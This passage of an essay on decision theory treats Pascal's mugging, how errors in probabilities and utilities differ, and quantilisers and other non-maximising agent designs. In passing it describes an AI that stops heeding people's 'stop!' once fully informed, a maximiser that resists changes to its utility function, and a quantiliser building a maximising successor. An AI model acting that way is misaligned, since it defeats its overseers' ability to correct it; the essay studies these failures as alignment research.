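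Russell uses the factor of 225 to argue that Pascal, with an estimate of 10⁻¹², should refuse a mugger whose offer seems to be worth 100 times the wallet. By the corrected formula, Pascal should accept that offer, and even one that seems to be worth half the wallet. He should refuse a hundredfold offer only if his estimate is above about 10⁻⁸·⁵, as it is for fewer than 2% of muggers. For about nine muggers in ten, allowing for error makes the offer look better.

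The correction is upward even though Pascal's estimates tend to be too high. When he estimates 10⁻¹², the evidential probability is as likely to be below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ as above it. But there is about a 5% chance that it exceeds his estimate, possibly by a factor of thousands, and those cases raise the average. Unlikely, very large values therefore dominate the correction, just as they dominate the mugger's offer.

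Whether Pascal raises or lowers his estimate therefore depends on how sure he was beforehand. If the standard deviation of his prior were 0.5 instead of 2, he would lower an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of about 4,000. Larger errors in his estimates would not have that effect, because they would only bring his corrected probability closer to the prior average, which in Russell's version is 4 × 10⁻¹² and so higher than the estimate.

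Russell's main conclusion still holds after allowing for error in the estimates. The correction changes which offers Pascal should accept, but it is always finite, so some offer is always large enough. With an estimate of 10⁻⁸, for example, he should refuse an offer that seems worth 200 times the wallet and accept one that seems worth 250 times. Unless his utility is bounded, a mugger who learns about the correction can raise the promise to offset it.

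### Shrinking a large claim towards experience

Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that properly allowing for error does defeat the mugger. His 2011 post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, is mainly about donors who rank charities by rough calculations. He proposes the usual correction for the optimiser's curse, which moves estimates towards the prior average, with the least reliable moving furthest.

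For the mugging, Karnofsky supposes that the values of a person's possible actions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Weighting the claim and the prior by their reliability gives

adjusted value = X × (1/X²) / (1/X² + 1) = X/(X² + 1)

which is just under 1/X when X is large. A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth 0.099 and a claim of 1,000 is worth 0.001, so the mugger weakens his case by promising more. Someone who merely gave the mugger's story a 99.99% chance of being false would value it at 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit.

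Russell and Karnofsky reach opposite results because they treat the size of the promise differently. In Russell's models, the chance that the mugger is honest does not depend on how much he promises. Karnofsky makes the error grow in proportion to the claim and assumes a prior with an extremely thin tail.

Most of the dispute has been about that prior. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, calculates that the prior makes an action 10 standard deviations above the mean about 10²² times less likely than an average one, which practically rules out the mugger's claim in advance. Such a prior also does badly on checkable cases. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, while a normal distribution allows only one charity in hundreds of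 billions to be 7 standard deviations above the mean. MIRI, which works on the kind of risk that Kaas thinks donors should take seriously, funded his post. The philosopher Toby Ord, who accepts the general method, commented on Karnofsky's post that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior fits the mugger's case.

Karnofsky replied that the exact shape of the prior is not essential, as long as the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. Suppose it falls in proportion to 1/X^1.5. A promise 100 times as large is then 1,000 times less likely to be true, so its expected value is a tenth as large. If the probability instead falls in proportion to 1/X^0.5, the larger promise has ten times the expected value, and the mugger can make the offer worth accepting by promising enough. Karnofsky thinks priors of this second kind have strange implications everywhere and takes this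 as a reason to reject them. Kaas objects that unwelcome implications are not evidence about the world, and Kosonen makes a similar objection about the St Petersburg game.

Kaas also warns against counting the prior twice. When Pascal gives the mugger a chance of 10⁻¹⁶, that figure presumably already reflects everything he knows about strangers who promise magic, so adjusting it towards his experience again would be a mistake. Karnofsky's method is better suited to a raw claim, such as a charity's own calculation of the good it does.

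### Adaptive muggers and honest long shots

A lottery ticket and an advance-fee scam, in which a stranger asks for a small payment to release a fortune, both offer a slim chance of riches for little money. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* uses them to separate honest long shots from offers designed to exploit the recipient. A lottery's jackpot doesn't depend on what a particular buyer thinks of his chances, but a scammer can keep changing the story until the victim pays.

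Russell ends with an example in which nobody chooses the benefits to fit the donors' estimates. People who want to do good must choose between nets that reliably prevent fevers and "magical machines" that would help far more people if they worked. The strange advice to trust whoever looks least honest no longer follows, because for the fixed promise in the table, a higher estimate always makes the offer better. Errors in the estimates still matter, and donors who know that they tend to overrate long shots should lower their estimates for them.

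Honest long shots also differ in how much anyone can find out about them. Kaas discusses a search for asteroids that cost about $100 million and ruled out an imminent collision large enough to cause human extinction. Such impacts happen about once in 100 million years, so the chance of an impact in any given century is about one in a million. He roughly calculates that the search saved one present life per $10,000. If the probability could be wrong by up to a factor of ten either way, the cost is between $1,000 and $100,000 per life. An error of that size could change which charity a donor prefers, but it would not make the search worthless, and further study of the sky can narrow the range.

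Learning more may not help Pascal against a mugger who adapts his offer. A genuine magician would have no obvious need to know Pascal's probability, so asking for it is evidence of fraud. If Pascal lowers his estimate by a factor of a thousand in response, the mugger can ask again and promise a thousand times as much. Pascal could refuse to answer, or adopt a known policy of never paying, which would give the gang no reason to approach him. But Kaas points out that one can change the story so that these strategic reasons no longer apply.

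A more general defence is to make the probability fall as the promised reward grows, as Hanson's penalty does. One commenter on *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* proposed a rule of this kind, but if applied to everything, it would also dismiss honest long shots with very large rewards. The post says it would be better to penalise only adversaries, but acknowledges that an adversary much cleverer than the agent would look just like an honest opportunity.

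Tiny probabilities cause trouble even without a mugger. The philosophers Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal may discount the mugger's reward if keeping the wallet might bring him many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. But finite rewards for handing over the wallet and for keeping it cancel only if they balance exactly. Otherwise, tiny differences between the probabilities determine what the agent does, as Yudkowsky noted for an AI that calculates them. If the AI's estimation errors are larger than those differences, the errors will determine what it does.

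## Whether wrong probabilities and wrong utilities are the same failure

A wrong probability can lead a maximiser to hand its wallet to a mugger, and a wrong utility function can lead it to steal an exam paper. In both cases the agent chooses an option because it has scored that option too highly. Muggings that depend on a mistaken probability are therefore largely cases of Goodhart's law, with probabilities in place of utilities. Bostrom's original story is not such a case, because the probabilities in it are right.

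### Errors in the product

An error in a probability or a utility affects a maximiser's decision only through the product of the two. The table compares an agent that overestimates a mugger's honesty with one that badly misjudges the value of a likely outcome. All other outcomes of these two options have zero utility.

| Case | Probability used | Right probability | Utility used | True utility | Product used | Right product |
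|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 100 | 0.01 |
| Overrated outcome | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | −50 | 90 | −45 |

If each agent could instead keep a wallet worth 1, both choose wrongly, and we cannot tell from the products alone which factor was wrong. The optimiser's curse can also arise from either factor, since a wide search will find options whose products are too high, whether the error is in the probability or the utility.

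The search will mostly exploit errors in whichever factor the agent knows less accurately. Suppose the errors in probability and utility, measured in powers of ten, are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for probabilities, as in Russell's second model, and 1 for utilities. The variances are then 9 and 1, so on average nine tenths of an overestimate comes from the probability. If the product is 100,000 times too high, the probability accounts on average for 4.5 of the five powers of ten.

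*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats the two kinds of error alike in trained AI systems, because developers cannot tell whether a gap left by limited data or by a badly stated goal will lead to a Goodhart failure under strong optimisation. This argument is about what developers can know, so it does not establish that the two kinds of error do the same damage.

### Dividing up the error

Simple algebra divides the error in a product between the two factors. Let p be the probability the agent uses and q the right one, and let u be the utility it uses and v the true one. Then

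pu − qv = (p − q)v + q(u − v) + (p − q)(u − v)

The first term is the probability part, the second is the utility part, and the third is a joint part that is zero unless both the probability and the utility are wrong. The mugging's error of 99.99 is all in the probability part, and the overrated outcome's error of 135 is all in the utility part.

In the earlier school example, the head used both a proxy utility and an overconfident forecast, and scored drilling at 11 when the right figure was 4. Of that error of 7, 3.2 came from the probabilities, 3 from the utilities and 0.8 from their interaction. Correcting only the probabilities or only the utilities would not have changed her mind, because drilling would still have scored at least 7, compared with 5 for broad teaching.

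Sometimes the joint part is nearly the whole error. Suppose Pascal uses the figures in the table, but the reward is really worth only 10⁶ because each extra happy day counts for less than the last. The correct product is then 10⁻¹⁴. The probability part of his error is about 10⁻¹⁰, the utility part is 0.01 and the joint part is 99.99. He would keep his wallet if he corrected either factor, so it makes little sense to ask which mistake made him hand it over.

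### Exchanging one error for the other

There is a stronger argument that the two failures are the same, which is that one can often rewrite an error in probabilities as an error in utilities without changing any choice. Suppose an agent's options don't affect which state of the world is the actual one, and that utility may depend on the state as well as on what the agent gets. Choose any positive number k for each state, multiply the state's probability by k, and divide every utility in that state by k. The new probabilities add up to some number Z, which may not be 1, so divide them all by Z. For each state and option,

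(k × probability / Z) × (utility / k) = probability × utility / Z

Every option's expected utility is therefore divided by the same positive number, and the ranking of the options stays the same.

The walker with the umbrella is an easy case to check. Doubling the weight on rain and halving the utilities in rain gives:

| | Probability of rain | With umbrella: rain, dry | Without umbrella: rain, dry | Expected utility with | Expected utility without |
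|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Rewritten | 0.75 | 2.5, 5 | 0, 10 | 3.125 | 2.5 |

The second walker is more confident of rain but cares half as much about what happens to him in it. Both take the umbrella, and they would agree about any other option whose utilities we rescale in the same way. Economists call this an identification problem. Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, notes that in standard models with state-dependent preferences, only the products of probability and utility affect decisions.

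Pascal's mistake can be rewritten in this way too. If he uses 10⁻¹⁶ when the right probability is 10⁻²⁰, he behaves exactly like someone who has the right probability but values happy days 10,000 times too highly when the mugger is honest. Probability times utility is 100 for both. Any wrong probabilities can be converted into wrong utilities like this, as long as they are zero in the same states as the right ones.

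A more surprising exchange is possible in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of expected utility theory in which an agent's own acts have probabilities too. Provided that every utility u is above −1, multiply the probability of each outcome by 1 + u, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and replace each utility by u/(1 + u). An option whose expected utility was E now has E/(1 + E), which is higher whenever E is higher, so the ranking stays the same. In Bostrom's story, this gives two descriptions of Pascal:

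| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the mugger delivers, if Pascal pays | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.99 |
| Utility of the reward | 10¹⁸ | just under 1 |
| Utility of keeping the wallet | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of losing the wallet for nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of paying | 100 | 0.99 |

The first Pascal is almost sure that the mugger is lying, but sees no limit to how good an outcome can be. The second thinks that no outcome can be more than twice as good as keeping the wallet, but is almost sure he will get the reward if he pays. Their preferences are identical, although one could blame the first man's decision on an extravagant utility function and the second's on absurd credulity. The trick fails if utility is unbounded both above and below, because even replacing 1 + u with 1 + cu, for any nonzero constant c, would give some outcome a negative probability.

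A natural reply is that probabilities and utilities describe what an agent thinks and wants as well as what it chooses. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The second Pascal should be astonished when the mugger fails to return, but the first should not.

Further choices can also separate belief from value, given an assumption about what stays constant. *On expected utility, part 2* gives the example of someone who skips a walk to guard a garden against passing deer. The decision fits both a 1% chance of deer with a garden worth 150 walks and a 10% chance with a garden worth 15. We could offer the gardener a choice between a million dollars if the deer come and a million dollars if a particular ball is drawn from an urn of 20. Someone who puts the chance of deer at 1% will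 prefer the bet on the urn, while someone who puts it at 10% will prefer the bet on the deer. Or we could wait until the deer are in sight and ask the gardener to give up 20 walks to keep them away, which is worth doing if the garden is worth 150 walks but not if it is worth 15.

The first test works only if a million dollars is worth as much with deer in the garden as without. That is a safe assumption for deer, but Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that it fails for a bet on hyperinflation, since the winnings would buy very little. He suggests a different prize, a happy planet that appears far away and that nothing on Earth affects. Even this prize doesn't work for a bet on whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would be inside or outside it. In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the mugger claims that our world is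 a simulation, so it is hard to separate belief from value there.

### Mistakes in the ranking of outcomes

All these exchanges preserve the order of outcomes in each state, because they multiply by positive numbers or replace a larger utility with a number that is still larger. This limits the mistakes that wrong probabilities can cause. If one option is worse than another in every state, and the agent's choice does not affect which state is actual, an agent with the true utility function will never choose the worse option. That option has lower expected utility whatever probabilities the agent uses. For example, if stealing the exam paper is worse than teaching in every state, and the choice does not affect the state, a head with the true utility function will not steal it, whatever the forecast.

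An agent with the wrong utility function can choose the theft even if it knows exactly what will follow. The overrated outcome in the first table has a true utility of −50 and a proxy utility of 100. Changing its probability changes the size of its true contribution to expected utility but can't make that contribution positive, so an error in probability alone could not have made this outcome look better than nothing.

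Other errors in utility do have a counterpart in probability. The walker's proxy of 2, 4 and 8 ranked the outcomes correctly but got the gaps wrong. It made the umbrella better by 2 in rain and worse by 4 in dry weather, when both figures should have been 5. A walker with true utilities who puts the chance of rain at 43% would weigh the two options in the same proportions, and also leave the umbrella at home. So an error in probability can always be restated as an error in utility, apart from the complication about zeros, but the reverse holds only for some errors, and not for a wrong ranking.

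### A bound for both errors

When the errors in utility and probability are both small, a single formula bounds the harm they can do together. Suppose true utility lies between 0 and B, the proxy utility is within e of it for every outcome, and the proxy probabilities are within d of the evidential ones in total variation for every option. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

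1. Calculate an option's expected utility with the agent's own figures, then replace the proxy utilities with true ones. No utility changes by more than e, so the average doesn't either.
2. Replace the proxy probabilities with the evidential ones. This shifts at most d of probability from some outcomes to others, and no shift between outcomes can matter more than the full range B, so the average changes by at most Bd.
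3. The agent's figure for every option is therefore within e + Bd of its true expected utility. As in the proof of the 2e bound, the option it chooses can fall short of the best one by at most twice that amount.

loss ≤ 2e + 2Bd

If utilities run from 0 to 100, the proxy is never off by more than 5, and the probabilities are within 0.02 of the right ones, a head loses at most 14 in expected utility, 10 from the proxy and 4 from the probabilities. The wrong probabilities alone can cause the full loss of 4. For example, if two programmes each end in either 0 or 100, with right chances of success of 52% and 48%, a head who gives both 50% may pick the worse one.

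The formula multiplies the probability error by B, so a low ceiling on utility protects Pascal from a mugger, and without a ceiling the formula gives no limit on the loss. A ceiling is less useful against ordinary errors. When d is 0.01, the loss can still reach 2% of the range between the worst and best outcomes, which is 20,000 happy days if B is 10⁶.

Kadane and Chuang (1978) found a similar divide in statistics. In *Stable Decision Problems*, they call a decision problem stable, roughly, if small errors in both the probabilities and the loss function lead to only small extra losses. They proved that a bounded loss function meeting a continuity condition is stable whatever the probabilities, but squared error is always unstable if the unknown quantity can be any real number. For example, suppose a forecaster has to guess a quantity that is really 0, and loses the square of the error. If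 the forecaster wrongly gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a value of one million, and the rest to 0, they will guess the average, 1,000, and lose a million.

The ceiling also protects Pascal only if he is sure enough of it. At the end of Russell's dialogue, Arnauld asks Pascal how confident he is about his utilities. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 90% chance that his true utility function has a ceiling of 10⁶ and a 10% chance that every happy day counts equally, with the first day worth 1 on both views. The offer of 10¹⁸ days at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is still worth about 10, so he pays. Uncertainty about his utilities protects him no better than uncertainty about his probabilities, because the mugger can raise the offer to make up for either.

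A ceiling on utilities does not correct a wrong ranking. If the proxy gives its top score to the worst possible outcome, e is as large as B, and under the formula the agent can lose everything even when its probabilities are perfect. The scale in the first table already has a top and a bottom, yet it still overrates an outcome. Narrowing the scale further would leave the outcomes in the same wrong order.

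### Errors over many steps

For agents that act repeatedly, the corresponding result in reinforcement learning is the simulation lemma. It compares the total reward that a fixed policy would earn in the real environment with the total that an imperfect model predicts. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states it as

error in total reward ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γ × t × V/(2(1 − γ))

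Here r is the largest error in any single reward, and t is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. V is the highest possible total reward. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also gives a version that separates reward errors from transition-probability errors at each step.

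Suppose γ is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, so V is 100. If r and t are both 0.001, the reward term is 0.1 and the probability term is 4.95. The probability term is about fifty times as large because a wrong prediction about the next state can affect every later step, while a wrong reward affects only its own step. On long plans, errors in probability can therefore matter more than errors in utility, even when utility is bounded.

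The formula is too pessimistic when the probability error is large. If t were 0.1, the second term would be 495, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) derives a bound that grows less than proportionally with the error in the transition probabilities and cannot be improved, even by a constant factor.

### How far evidence can correct each error

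Perhaps the most important difference is that events can prove a probability wrong. *On expected utility, part 2* observes that some people are better forecasters than others, but that for many things there is no "true utility" to get right. *Bayesian Mindset* similarly argues that separating probabilities from utilities would let people debate probabilities impersonally and accountably, and treat differences in what they care about as a separate kind of disagreement.

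This contrast may be too sharp for values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that standard decision theory treats facts as uncertain but an agent's values as fixed. They extend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to agents that refine their values through reflection, and prove a theorem about the worth of doing so that parallels the standard theorem on gathering information. Their result suggests that people can improve their values by thinking about them, but it provides no outside standard that could show those values to be wrong, as the weather can for a forecast.

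The contrast may also be too sharp for probabilities. Evidence only updates the probabilities an agent starts with, and Matolcsi doubts that there is one correct starting point. He thinks a friend who gives a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room must be mistaken in some important sense. Yet Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by program length, and the friend's hypothesis is short in a programming language with Bigfoot built in. Enough evidence would eventually make the choice of language irrelevant, but nobody has unlimited evidence. For a mugger's claim, a difference of about 13 bits in program length turns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ into 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal could not learn from any feasible track record which figure was better.

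Matolcsi adds that others could deliberately influence an agent's probabilities. A civilisation with vast resources might run many simulations of minds like the agent's. The agent would then have to take seriously the possibility that it is in one of them, and its forecasts would depend on what the simulators wanted it to see. The scenario is very speculative, but it would be a case of adversarial Goodhart's law applied to probabilities.

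A maximiser also has an incentive to correct its probabilities, but usually has none to correct its utilities. Accurate forecasts help with almost any goal, so it will usually welcome free evidence. It judges a proposed new utility function by its present one, so it will usually reject the change. But its incentive to correct its probabilities doesn't extend to changing its prior without new evidence. Suppose somebody offers Pascal a pill that would lower his probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻²⁰ without telling him anything about muggers. After taking it, he would turn down an offer from which he now expects a net gain of 99 happy days. He would therefore give up as many as 99 happy days to avoid the pill, just as an agent that wants paperclips would make sacrifices to go on wanting them.

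### Right and wrong in four combinations

Combining the two factors gives four cases:

| | Right probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Right utility** | The agent gets the highest expected true utility available. If utility has no ceiling, a mugger can still take its wallet. | The agent wants the right outcomes but misjudges how likely they are. It overpays for some long shots and neglects some real risks. If utility has a ceiling B, it loses at most 2Bd. |
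| **Wrong utility** | The agent predicts the results of its actions correctly and picks the one that scores highest on the wrong scale. It can lose as much as its options allow. | The agent makes both errors, which may add up, multiply or cancel out. |

Learning about the world improves an agent's probabilities but doesn't change its utility function. If that function is wrong, learning can make things worse. The pessimistic head in the first school example cared only about scores. If she learned that drilling's chance of success was really 0.5, she would switch from broad teaching to drilling, and expected true utility would fall from 5 to 4.

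Arbital has a much more drastic example, a case of fully updated deference. Programmers tell an AI that human values are whatever a certain definition picks out from human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it heeds people's warnings, so its ignorance keeps them safe. Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition, and it no longer learns anything from people shouting "stop!"

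### Misaligned or mistaken

One way to tell a misaligned agent from a mistaken one is to ask what it would do if it knew all the relevant facts. An agent that pays a mugger because it overestimates his honesty would keep its wallet if it learned he was lying, so it was mistaken. The fully informed AI with the heroin would carry on, so it is misaligned. However, the test doesn't cover gambles. A proxy that ranks outcomes correctly but gets the differences in value between them wrong passes the test, and still leads to bad decisions when the facts are uncertain.

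The distinction between wrong probabilities and wrong utilities also depends on what probabilities are. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists as one possibility that all possible worlds are real and a probability measures how much somebody cares about each one. On this view, Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ means he cares too much about worlds in which muggers keep their word, and an AI that shared it would be misaligned with people who care less about those worlds. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* accepts this view but rejects the apparent consequence that nobody's beliefs can be wrong. Somebody who treats probabilities as degrees of concern can still miscalculate or fail to account for something he has seen.

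Bostrom's Pascal makes neither mistake, since in the story he uses the right probability and his true utility function. The formula for the combined loss gives zero when e and d are both zero, so he loses no expected true utility by paying. Russell distinguishes this theoretical problem, that expected utility theory recommends sacrifices for minute chances, from the practical problem of misjudging those chances. Only the practical problem resembles a proxy failure.

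An AI that paid on somebody else's behalf might still be misaligned. True utility has to rank gambles as well as outcomes by the values of the people the AI serves. If those people would accept the offer after careful thought, the AI has served them well. If they would refuse because extra happy days matter less and less to them, the AI had the wrong utility function. If they would refuse because they ignore very small probabilities on principle, their preferences may fit no utility function at all, and the error was to give the AI the rule of maximising expected utility.

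An agent that is merely mistaken can still do serious harm. If Pascal's probability stays at 10⁻¹⁶ and his utility has no ceiling, a mugger could get not just his wallet but the remaining 30,000 happy days of his life by promising him more than 3 × 10²⁰ happy days in return. Pascal would agree, although at the right probability of 10⁻²⁰ that promise is worth only about three days.

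## Rules that stop short of full maximisation

A single large error about the value of stealing an exam paper, or about a mugger's honesty, can determine what a maximiser does. Several proposals therefore keep the proxy but change how the agent uses it.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed one such rule in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI with the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantiliser, chooses in three steps:

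1. Start with a base distribution, a set of possible actions with a probability for each, that people trust to be reasonably safe. It might describe what human traders do.
2. Rank the actions by proxy utility.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution and pick an action from it at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

When q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that the base distribution sometimes produces.

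The rule caps how often the agent takes any action. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Within the top fraction, the probabilities add up to q, so the agent has to multiply each by 1/q to make them add up to 1. Outside it, Q(a) is zero, and an action on the borderline gets something in between. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm the action does, which cannot be negative, then

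quantiliser's expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × c(a) / q = base distribution's expected harm / q

The agent does not need to know which actions are harmful.

One of the million teaching plans, the theft of the exam paper, has a wrongly high score. A maximiser always steals the paper. If the base distribution gives every plan the same probability and q is 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the top 10,000 plans, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the paper.

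Similar reasoning applies to Pascal's mugging. If 1 in 1,000 trusted actions is paying the mugger and q is 0.1, the agent pays at most 1 time in 100, even though it ranks paying first. Raising the promise from 10¹⁸ happy days to 10¹⁰⁰ doesn't make the agent more likely to pay, because it uses only the order of the scores and paying is already first.

A quantiliser with q at 0.1 can make no event more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This cap is stricter than a KL penalty, which can stay small even when an agent makes a nearly impossible event trillions of times more likely.

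### The best guarantee against a hidden error

Taylor also proved that, under certain assumptions, no other rule gives a better guarantee. *Another view of quantilizers* presents the result as a game in which an imaginary adversary, who knows the agent's strategy, chooses which actions the proxy overrates. The designers know only that the proxy overrates actions by at most k on average under the base distribution.

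1. The adversary looks for the action whose probability the agent has multiplied the most, say by t.
2. It puts all the overrating there. An action with base probability D(a) can be overrated by k/D(a) before the average exceeds k. The agent takes this action with probability t × D(a), so it loses t × k on average.
3. The agent therefore has to limit t. Under that limit, it gets the highest proxy score by giving the best actions t times their base probability until the total reaches 1. By then it has used the top 1/t of the distribution, which makes it a quantiliser with q = 1/t.

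The true utility it can count on is

guaranteed true utility = average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q

Suppose the scores of the plans that teachers usually propose follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy overrates those plans by 0.01 on average.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected loss, k/q | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
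| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is highest when q is about 2.6%. If the proxy overrated plans by only 0.001 on average, the best q would be about 0.3%, so a better proxy justifies more optimisation.

This result depends on which kinds of error are possible, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to other cases. Quantilising gives the best guarantee if there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its score, but none to how much worse. If the only limit is on how much worse it can be, either maximising or imitation does better. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. An adversary can then add an enormous hidden benefit to something people do more often than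 the agent, and a matching hidden harm to something the agent does more often. The average for people's behaviour stays the same, but the agent can lose any amount.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three video games, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In each game the proxy differed from the true goal. A one-legged robot, for example, had to hop forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards. A system trained to maximise the proxy leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilisers achieved more of the true goal than the maximisers did in all three games, but only the robot quantiliser with q at 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey suggests that such gaps arise partly because a trained system only approximates a true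 quantiliser.

### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantiliser is only as safe as its base distribution, whose safety is hard to verify when dangerous actions are rare. If people record 1,000 demonstrations and none does harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. With q at 0.01, the agent could then do harm up to 30% of the time.

How the world is divided into options can matter too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a robot that explores everywhere, lists the places where its reward reading is high, and picks one at random to stay in. If the shower is the only place with a falsely high reading and 20 other places have accurate high readings, the robot ends up in the shower about 5% of the time. But if its designers had divided the shower into 100 positions and counted each as a place, it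 would end up there 83% of the time. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour avoids this, because dividing an action into variants also divides its probability among them.

Human behaviour has its own drawbacks as a base distribution. A very accurate model of a person might assign 99% probability to one next action, and a quantiliser with q at 0.1 could then do something different at most 10% of the time. The cap also applies to good ideas. If human scientists would propose a certain cure once in a million attempts, the quantiliser will propose it at most once in 100,000. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* mentions both this loss of utility and the reliance on a well-understood base distribution.

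Selecting from the top fraction gives little assurance if nobody has checked what the agent selects from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* measures optimisation pressure similarly, by how small a top fraction of possible trained models a developer would accept. The distribution of those models depends on the training objective, the algorithm, its starting point and the network's design. Nobody has checked that this distribution is safe, so a model from its top tenth could still be dangerous.

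A quantiliser can also be hard to build. For a moderate q, an agent can draw a few dozen actions from a model of human behaviour and pick from the best. For a q of one in a billion, it would need billions of draws. In a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantiliser an open problem.

### Many choices and vast harms

A small risk at each step can become a large one over many steps. An agent that pays 1% of muggers has a 63% chance of paying at least one of the first hundred it meets. Worse, a series of ordinary steps can add up to something that people almost never do. Suppose stealing the exam paper takes six steps, such as borrowing a key and staying late, and a trusted person takes each with probability 0.1. If the steps are independent, they complete the theft one time in a million. An agent that quantilises each step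 separately with q = 0.1 may take every step with probability 1.

Quantilising whole plans solves this, because the theft then has a probability of at most one in 100,000. But choosing a complete plan in advance is usually impractical, since an agent has to react to events. The agent could instead choose step by step, adjusting the probabilities at each step for what it had already done, so that each whole plan was as likely as it would be if plans were chosen in advance. That requires an accurate account of how the steps depend on one another.

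One of those steps could be building another AI. The quantiliser's rule doesn't prevent it from building a successor that maximises, if doing so is in the top fraction of its options. The cap applies to the decision to build the successor, but not to what the successor does.

The guarantee also has a version of Pascal's problem. It caps the agent's expected harm at 1/q times the base distribution's, which helps only if the base distribution's expected harm is small. If ordinary actions have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of destroying 10¹⁸ happy days, their expected harm is 100 days, and with q at 0.1 the agent's could be 1,000. A quantiliser seldom gives in to a mugger, but anyone who relies on its guarantee still has to decide how much weight to give tiny chances of vast harm.

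### Setting the limit by the quality of the proxy

Taylor's rule does not specify q, but a later proposal, soft optimisation, derives it from the proxy's accuracy. By testing a learned function on data held back from training, researchers can put an upper limit on its average error in similar cases. If the proxy's average error is at most B on ordinary actions, it is at most B/q on a quantiliser's actions, by the same argument as for harm.

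Suppose a head teacher's ratings are off by an average of at most 1 point for the plans teachers usually propose, and she can tolerate an average error of 20 points. She should then set q no lower than 1/20, or 5%. If better ratings reduced the average error to 0.2 points, she could lower q to 1%.

In the full version, the agent has a probability distribution over what the true utility function might be and a limit on how misleading that distribution is. It considers every utility function compatible with the limit and chooses the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case true utility. This often makes it a quantiliser. Sometimes it also avoids the top of its ranking, where the scores are least reliable and an overrated outcome would appear. The proposal assumes that true utility lies between 0 and 1, which also limits how much utility a mugger can offer.

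Provable limits on error tend to be loose. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, researchers proved that the error rate was at most about 16%, though the true rate was probably 1.8%. Relying on the proven limit would make q about nine times as large as necessary and lose much of the proxy's potential benefit. An estimate from held-back data is more accurate, but it applies only to situations like those in the data.

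One reader commented that the proposal limits the damage from Goodhart's curse without removing it, since the agent still slightly favours options with upward errors. The reader also expected developers to be constantly tempted to allow slightly more optimisation, and to notice only afterwards that they had gone too far. The reply was that a limit derived from theory might be easier to respect than one set by hand. That seems optimistic for competing companies, because they can also lower q by raising the error they will tolerate.

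### Aiming at a target

Another approach gives the agent a level to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* argues that safety researchers should spend considerably more effort on agents that don't maximise an objective function. It notes that quantilisers still depend on a proxy utility function, and explores designs that avoid utility functions altogether.

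Suppose a head teacher wants an average test score of 75, not the highest possible. Stealing the exam paper would raise the score to 100, which misses the target, so she has no reason to consider it. But a terrible plan that she expects to produce exactly 75 is as acceptable to her as a good one. A target therefore protects against options with extreme scores, but not against errors in the middle of the range. A researcher on the aspiration project wants agents to choose among acceptable plans by explicit safety criteria rather than at random. Those criteria are also a proxy, so an agent that maximised them would reintroduce the problem of maximising a proxy.

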